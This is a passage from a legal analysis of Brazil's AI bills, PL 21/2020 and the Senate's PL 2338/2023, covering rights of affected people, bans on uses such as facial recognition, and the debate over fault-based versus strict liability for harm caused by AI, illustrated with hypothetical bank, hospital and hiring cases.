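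The Consumer Code helps her even less, because she is not buying anything from the retailer. It is more useful to someone refused a loan, who is the bank's customer and has a right to clear information about its services. CDR itself conceded that Brazilian law still dealt adequately with transparency, and cited both statutes. It wanted the new law to reinforce those rules and add a right to human review. The argument that existing law is enough is therefore fairly strong on information but weak on review, which a rejected applicant needs most.

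### Driverless cars and the cost of bans

At the Chamber's hearing in July 2021, Rafael Sebben of Fenainfo warned that Brazil would become the only country unable to run driverless cars, because the law would not allow a journey without human involvement. He predicted that every set of traffic lights would need an officer to check the software's choices, and that every pupil with an AI tutor would need a teacher on call day and night. He also cited coffee sorting, where a simple neural network can examine 100,000 beans a minute.

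Sebben cited no article in his slides, and the original bill contained no general rule of this kind. Its nearest clause, in article 9, required whoever set up a system to shut it down if human control was no longer possible. His description is much closer to PL 5051/2019, a Senate bill that Sarlet and colleagues reproduce. Article 4 of that bill said that AI decision systems would "always" be auxiliary to human decision-making. He was most likely attacking that bill, or attributing its rule to PL 21/2020.

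The objection has some force against PL 5051/2019, since a driverless car cannot wait for someone to approve each turn. But the same article set the level of human supervision according to the type, seriousness and implications of the decision, so sorting coffee would presumably have needed very little. The objection does not apply to CDR's request for human review, which would take place after a decision. Silva and colleagues made a more demanding request, that a system that could affect fundamental rights should not go on sale unless people could monitor it, interrupt it and reverse its decisions, but this would not require them to approve every action.

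Sebben also complained that the duties of AI agents and the impact report would burden AI with bureaucracy. Both were gone from the bill by September. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that Canziani was responding to such industry complaints.

Opponents of bans argued that a prohibition written in advance also stops useful systems, so the manifesto called for sector regulators to judge each use in context. How many useful systems a ban stops depends on its wording. Sarlet and colleagues proposed the kind of ban industry feared, on systems that create obstacles to the United Nations' sustainable development goals. A developer could hardly apply that test before building anything.

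CDR's list was more precise, but its ban on facial recognition was broader than its reasons supported. CDR justified the ban by the racial bias and mass surveillance that come with police use, yet the final list covers facial recognition in public spaces generally. Elsewhere in the submission, CDR gives a private facial-recognition system in a metro as an example of a project whose impact assessment should involve outsiders, which would be pointless if the system were illegal. The concern about policing did have a basis, though. Silva and colleagues cite a January 2022 news report that a facial-recognition system in Ceará, Bismarck's state, had included a photograph of the American actor Michael B. Jordan among the suspects in a massacre.

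### The rights in the Senate's bill

PL 2338/2023, as the Senate passed it in December 2024, sets out two levels of rights. Everyone affected by an AI system has a right to know that they are interacting with one, a right to privacy and data protection, and a right to non-discrimination, which includes the correction of unlawful bias. People affected by a high-risk system can also demand an explanation, contest the result and ask for a review. They also have a right to human review, which depends on the context, the risk and the state of the technology.

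The Senate's bill classifies recruitment tools as high-risk. Its right to an explanation covers recommendations and predictions, so a job applicant whom a tool ranked fortieth could use it even if a recruiter made the final choice. The bill also requires an algorithmic impact assessment for high-risk systems, with conclusions made public subject to trade secrets. This requirement is similar to the PT amendment that the Chamber had rejected three years earlier. The bill does not ban driverless cars, but it classifies them as high-risk when they could endanger people.

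The Senate accepted part of CDR's list of bans. Its bill prohibits autonomous weapons, social scoring by public authorities, and systems that use personality or past behaviour to assess someone's risk of committing a crime. It classifies emotion recognition as high-risk instead of banning it. The bill bans real-time facial recognition in public spaces in principle, but allows the police to use it for several purposes, including finding missing people and recapturing fugitives.

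## Who would pay for harm: the dispute over fault-based liability

Suppose a bank's fraud-detection software wrongly freezes a customer's account, and she loses the deposit on a flat because she cannot pay in time. Under fault-based liability, she has to prove that the bank or its software supplier was careless, for example by skipping a test or ignoring a warning. Under strict liability, she only has to prove that the software made the error and that it cost her the deposit. The bank must then pay even if it took reasonable care.

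Fault is the ordinary rule in Brazilian law, but Gastaldo (2025), in *Responsabilidade civil por danos causados por sistemas de inteligência artificial*, lists exceptions. Strict liability has applied to railways since 1912, to nuclear operators since 1977 and to airlines since 1986. It also covers the state under the 1988 Constitution and suppliers under the Consumer Code. Article 927 of the 2002 Civil Code extends it to anyone whose normal activity, by its nature, puts other people's rights at risk. Gastaldo, a state attorney in São Paulo, explains that accident victims could rarely prove fault because they knew much less about the machines than the companies did.

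According to Ehrardt Júnior and França Netto (2022), in *O marco regulatório da Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*, article 9 of Bismarck's original bill made AI agents answerable for a system's decisions as the law provided and based on their role. The original bill did not specify whether liability required fault, but Canziani's rewrite made fault the rule.

### Article 6, item VI

Under item VI, whoever writes liability rules for AI "must" base them on fault. The item would not have decided a lawsuit by itself, and a judge hearing the bank customer's case would still have started from the existing codes. A later Congress could still have passed a strict liability rule. The item's main effect would probably have been on interpretation, since a judge unsure how an older statute applied to AI could have taken it as a sign of what Congress preferred. Mayer Brown's *Projeto de Lei sobre o desenvolvimento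 e aplicação de Inteligência Artificial* (2021), a law firm's summary for clients, presented fault as the general rule without mentioning the special paragraphs on consumers and public bodies.

Item VI's preference for fault applies "unless the law provides otherwise". Ehrardt Júnior and França Netto, citing a 2021 article in the legal news outlet JOTA by the civil-law professor Anderson Schreiber, objected that any contrary rule could easily displace it. Article 927 of the Civil Code is arguably such a rule. If a court agreed, item VI would have changed very little for risky uses of AI, but if the court treated item VI as the more specific and more recent law, fault would have prevailed. The wording supports either reading, so it would not have given companies much certainty.

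Item VI also requires liability rules to consider the "effective participation" of each agent in the chain of development and operation. Ehrardt Júnior and França Netto cite the lawyer Filipe Medon, who counts designers, programmers, operators and users among the people who can affect how a system behaves. They doubt that anyone could reliably measure each person's share in a complex system. A proposal that the European Parliament adopted in October 2020 handled this problem by concentrating liability on the operator, who controls the risks of running the system.

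The rules must also consider the specific harm to be avoided or remedied, whereas Ehrardt Júnior and França Netto would have considered the risk a system creates. Finally, the rules must consider how agents can show compliance through "reasonable efforts" consistent with international standards and best market practice. If hardly any recruitment firms test their software for racial bias, a defendant that doesn't test could argue that it followed the practice of its market. A judge could answer that common practice isn't the same as best practice, but the job applicant would have to find out what the best practice was.

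### Consumers and public bodies

Two paragraphs of article 6, as reproduced in *Carta de Sugestões* (Veiga and Marcilio, 2022), limit the preference for fault. The first makes an agent liable to consumers regardless of fault when the use of AI involves a consumer relation. The second makes public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, liable for harm their agents cause to third parties, but lets them recover the money from whoever was responsible if that person acted with intent or negligence. It closely follows the Constitution, which an ordinary statute could not override.

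Many summaries miss a qualification in the consumer paragraph. The agent pays only "within the limit of its effective participation" in the harmful event, "observing" the Consumer Code. But under the Code, companies that share responsibility for harm to a consumer are generally jointly liable, so the consumer can claim the whole sum from any of them, and that company then has to recover the others' shares.

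The paragraph therefore preserves strict liability but puts joint liability in doubt. It doesn't mention joint liability, and its reference to the Code is a good argument that joint liability survives. On a literal reading, though, a bank responsible for a third of the harm would owe only a third of the compensation, and the customer would have to seek the rest from a software company she had never dealt with. Ehrardt Júnior and França Netto saw little more in these two paragraphs than a repetition of existing law, which seems too generous a reading of the consumer paragraph.

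### The critics' argument

On 27 October 2021, four weeks after the Chamber's vote, a group of jurists published an open letter asking the Senate to change item VI. Gastaldo reports that they warned the item would make fault practically impossible to prove and let everyone in the chain escape responsibility.

Part of the difficulty is that companies disclose little about how their systems work, and even a full explanation may mean nothing to someone without technical training. Ehrardt Júnior and França Netto exaggerate when they conclude that item VI puts "insurmountable obstacles" in the victim's way, because courts can appoint experts and Brazil's 2015 Code of Civil Procedure lets judges shift the burden of proof when one side could hardly meet it. But the victim would depend on the judge being willing to do this, and a long technical dispute is expensive.

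CDR worried instead that a special rule could weaken existing protections. It saw no technical reason to treat an AI system sold as a product differently from any other product under the Consumer Code. It also complained that item VI would put the burden of proof on consumers. The consumer paragraph mostly resolves that complaint, and CDR acknowledged that the Consumer Code already settles liability in consumer cases. Its concern is more convincing for people who are not consumers and would have to rely on article 927.

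CDR also had item VI in mind when it warned that executives could blame an algorithm for price-fixing. It took that defence seriously because the software may act without an explicit human order. This is a fairly weak objection to item VI, because the 2011 competition law, which the approved text left in force, already holds companies responsible for infringements regardless of fault. Managers are liable only if they were at fault, but that was true before the bill.

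Silva and colleagues at IRIS argued that companies that use AI accept some risk of error, so it would be unfair to leave the people they harm to bear the losses. In a country as unequal as Brazil, they wrote, those people are often already vulnerable. They proposed strict liability for organisations, which would compensate the victim promptly and then settle among themselves who was to blame. Individual employees, researchers, programmers and users would be liable only if they were at fault.

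### The defence of fault

Other jurists replied to the open letter in February 2022. According to Gastaldo, they argued that strict liability removes the incentive to invest in the technology and use it. He attributes a fuller version of the argument, from 2024, to the lawyer Eduarda Chacon Rosas, who argued that strict liability would hold back research and useful systems in health, education and public security, and drive business from Brazil to countries with looser rules. She said it would also favour large companies, which can absorb legal risk more easily than start-ups can.

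Gastaldo, citing the commercial-law scholar Fábio Ulhoa Coelho, replies that manufacturers already estimate how many accidents their products will cause and include the cost in the price, so all their customers share the loss. Strict liability also gives companies a reason to spend money on safety whenever that costs less than compensation. On this view, a fault rule only for AI would be a subsidy at the victims' expense.

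This answers the general argument about investment, but not entirely the one about start-ups. A bank can estimate its losses from thousands of past errors, while a new company with an untried product has little data and could fail after one large claim. The European Parliament's proposal would have made operators of high-risk systems strictly liable, but it partly addressed this problem by capping liability at 2 million euros for death or injury and 1 million for other significant harm. Ehrardt Júnior and França Netto criticise the caps because one failure can injure many people at once.

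Supporters of fault-based liability also pointed to the number of companies involved. One firm may collect the data, another train the model and a third adapt it for a bank, and it seems unfair to make a minor contributor pay for all the harm. Gastaldo counters that long production chains were one of the reasons lawmakers abandoned fault, since an outsider can't tell which participant made the mistake. He seems right about the victim's claim. Liability in proportion to each company's role is a sensible way to divide the compensation among the companies, which they can do after one of them has paid the victim. The European Parliament's proposal took the same approach, making operators jointly liable to the victim and dividing the liability among them proportionally.

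### Three claims under the approved text

The Consumer Code, in the 2022 edition by the municipal consumer-protection office Procon Niterói, expressly covers banking and credit, so the customer with the frozen account would not have had to prove fault. The main criticism therefore does not apply to her case. If the bank had blamed its supplier and offered only part of the money, her problem would have been the bill's provision limiting liability to "effective participation".

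Suppose diagnostic software in a public hospital misses a patient's tumour and treatment starts too late. The Consumer Code covers services provided for payment, so it generally doesn't apply to free public care. The patient would instead claim against the state under the constitutional rule. Gastaldo says the courts consistently hold the state strictly liable when it imprisons someone after a mistaken identification, and he applies the same reasoning to facial recognition. Medical cases are harder, and he notes that each needs close analysis, but he thinks the use of AI doesn't change which liability rule applies. The criticism of item VI therefore mostly fails here too, unless the patient sues the software company directly.

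Even if the patient won, the money might not come soon. Veiga and Marcilio, researchers at the University of São Paulo's AI centre, pointed out that a victim of a public body's facial-recognition error would have to wait for a *precatório*, a court-ordered debt that the government pays through its budget. They proposed requiring companies that supply high-risk AI to the state to carry liability insurance. A hospital patient would face the same delay, and insurance would help with it more than any change to item VI.

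Suppose a retailer's software rejects a qualified black applicant because it has learned to mark down her postcode. The Consumer Code excludes employment relations, and neither of the bill's special paragraphs protects her, so the preference for fault applies in full. She could argue that automated screening is a risky activity under article 927, but the retailer would reply that Congress had considered AI specifically and chosen fault, and it could also cite its "reasonable efforts". Even without the bill she might have had to prove fault, since a court could find that screening CVs isn't risky enough for article 927. But the critics are right about her case, because the approved text would have weakened her argument further.

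A pedestrian hit by a self-driving car is better protected than the applicant. The Consumer Code treats everyone injured by a defective product or service as a consumer, so Gastaldo thinks the pedestrian could use its strict liability rule.

### Brasscom's milder version

Brasscom wanted to keep fault-based liability but make fault easier to prove. In his slides for the Commission of Jurists, Gallindo (2022) took article 42 of the LGPD as a model. He read it as fault-based, and noted that it makes data controllers jointly liable only if they were directly involved. But it lets a judge reverse the burden of proof, so that the company has to show it wasn't to blame. He thought an AI law should have a rule "in the same mould" because so many actors are involved.

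Lawyers disagree about his reading, since article 42 refers to a breach of data protection law and doesn't mention fault. His proposal would still have improved the job applicant's position. Once she had made a plausible case, a judge could have told the retailer to produce its test results, which she doesn't have. If the retailer had never tested the software, it would probably have lost. But the judge could have declined to reverse the burden of proof, and a retailer that had tested carefully would have owed her nothing.

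Gallindo and IRIS disagreed about companies, but they wanted nearly the same rule for individual programmers and employees, since both accepted fault-based liability with a reversed burden of proof.

### From the commission to the Senate's bill

Schreiber is listed among the speakers at the Commission of Jurists' panel on liability on 13 May 2022 (Senado Federal, 2022). Elsewhere in the Senado Federal's record of the hearings, a speaker said that if Brazilian law had a preference, it was undoubtedly for strict liability, and that a new technology such as AI would fall under it. *Nem subjetiva, nem objetiva* (Fernandes, 2022) called the choice between fault-based and strict liability a mistaken dichotomy, and the internet-policy research group LAPIN also saw difficulties in limiting the law to those two options.

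The commission's draft based the liability rule on a system's risk. Suppliers and operators of high-risk systems would be strictly liable, to the extent of their participation in the harm. For other systems, the law would presume fault, and the company would have to disprove it. Consumer cases would stay under the Consumer Code. Recruitment software counted as high-risk, so the job applicant would no longer have to prove negligence. The draft still limited liability to each agent's participation, which had also caused trouble in Canziani's text.

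The Senate dropped this scheme before it passed PL 2338/2023. The version it approved leaves consumer cases to the Consumer Code and other cases to the Civil Code and special statutes. A court decides which regime applies by considering the system's autonomy, its level of risk and the nature of the agents involved. The court reverses the burden of proof if the victim lacks the means to prove the claim or if how the system works makes proof excessively difficult.

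Those criteria are close to those in an amendment that deputy Bohn Gass proposed on the day of the Chamber's 2021 vote. It would have replaced the preference for fault with a case-by-case test based on the type of AI, its risk, its autonomy and the agents involved. The Chamber rejected it, but the October 2021 open letter recommended the same wording to the Senate. The rule on proof resembles Gallindo's proposal but gives the judge less discretion. The job applicant would be better off than under the approved text, but worse off than under the commission's draft, because the retailer could still win by showing it had taken proper care.

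In 2025 Canziani said that existing codes might make new liability legislation unnecessary, a change from her own bill, which had directed lawmakers to prefer fault-based liability. Her later view is surprisingly close to that of Gastaldo, who thinks strict liability already protects victims adequately and sees no urgent need for special rules on AI. If Congress left liability out of the new law, the bank customer and the patient would lose little. The job applicant would still have article 927 and the judge's general power to shift the burden of proof, but no rule would require the judge to use that power.
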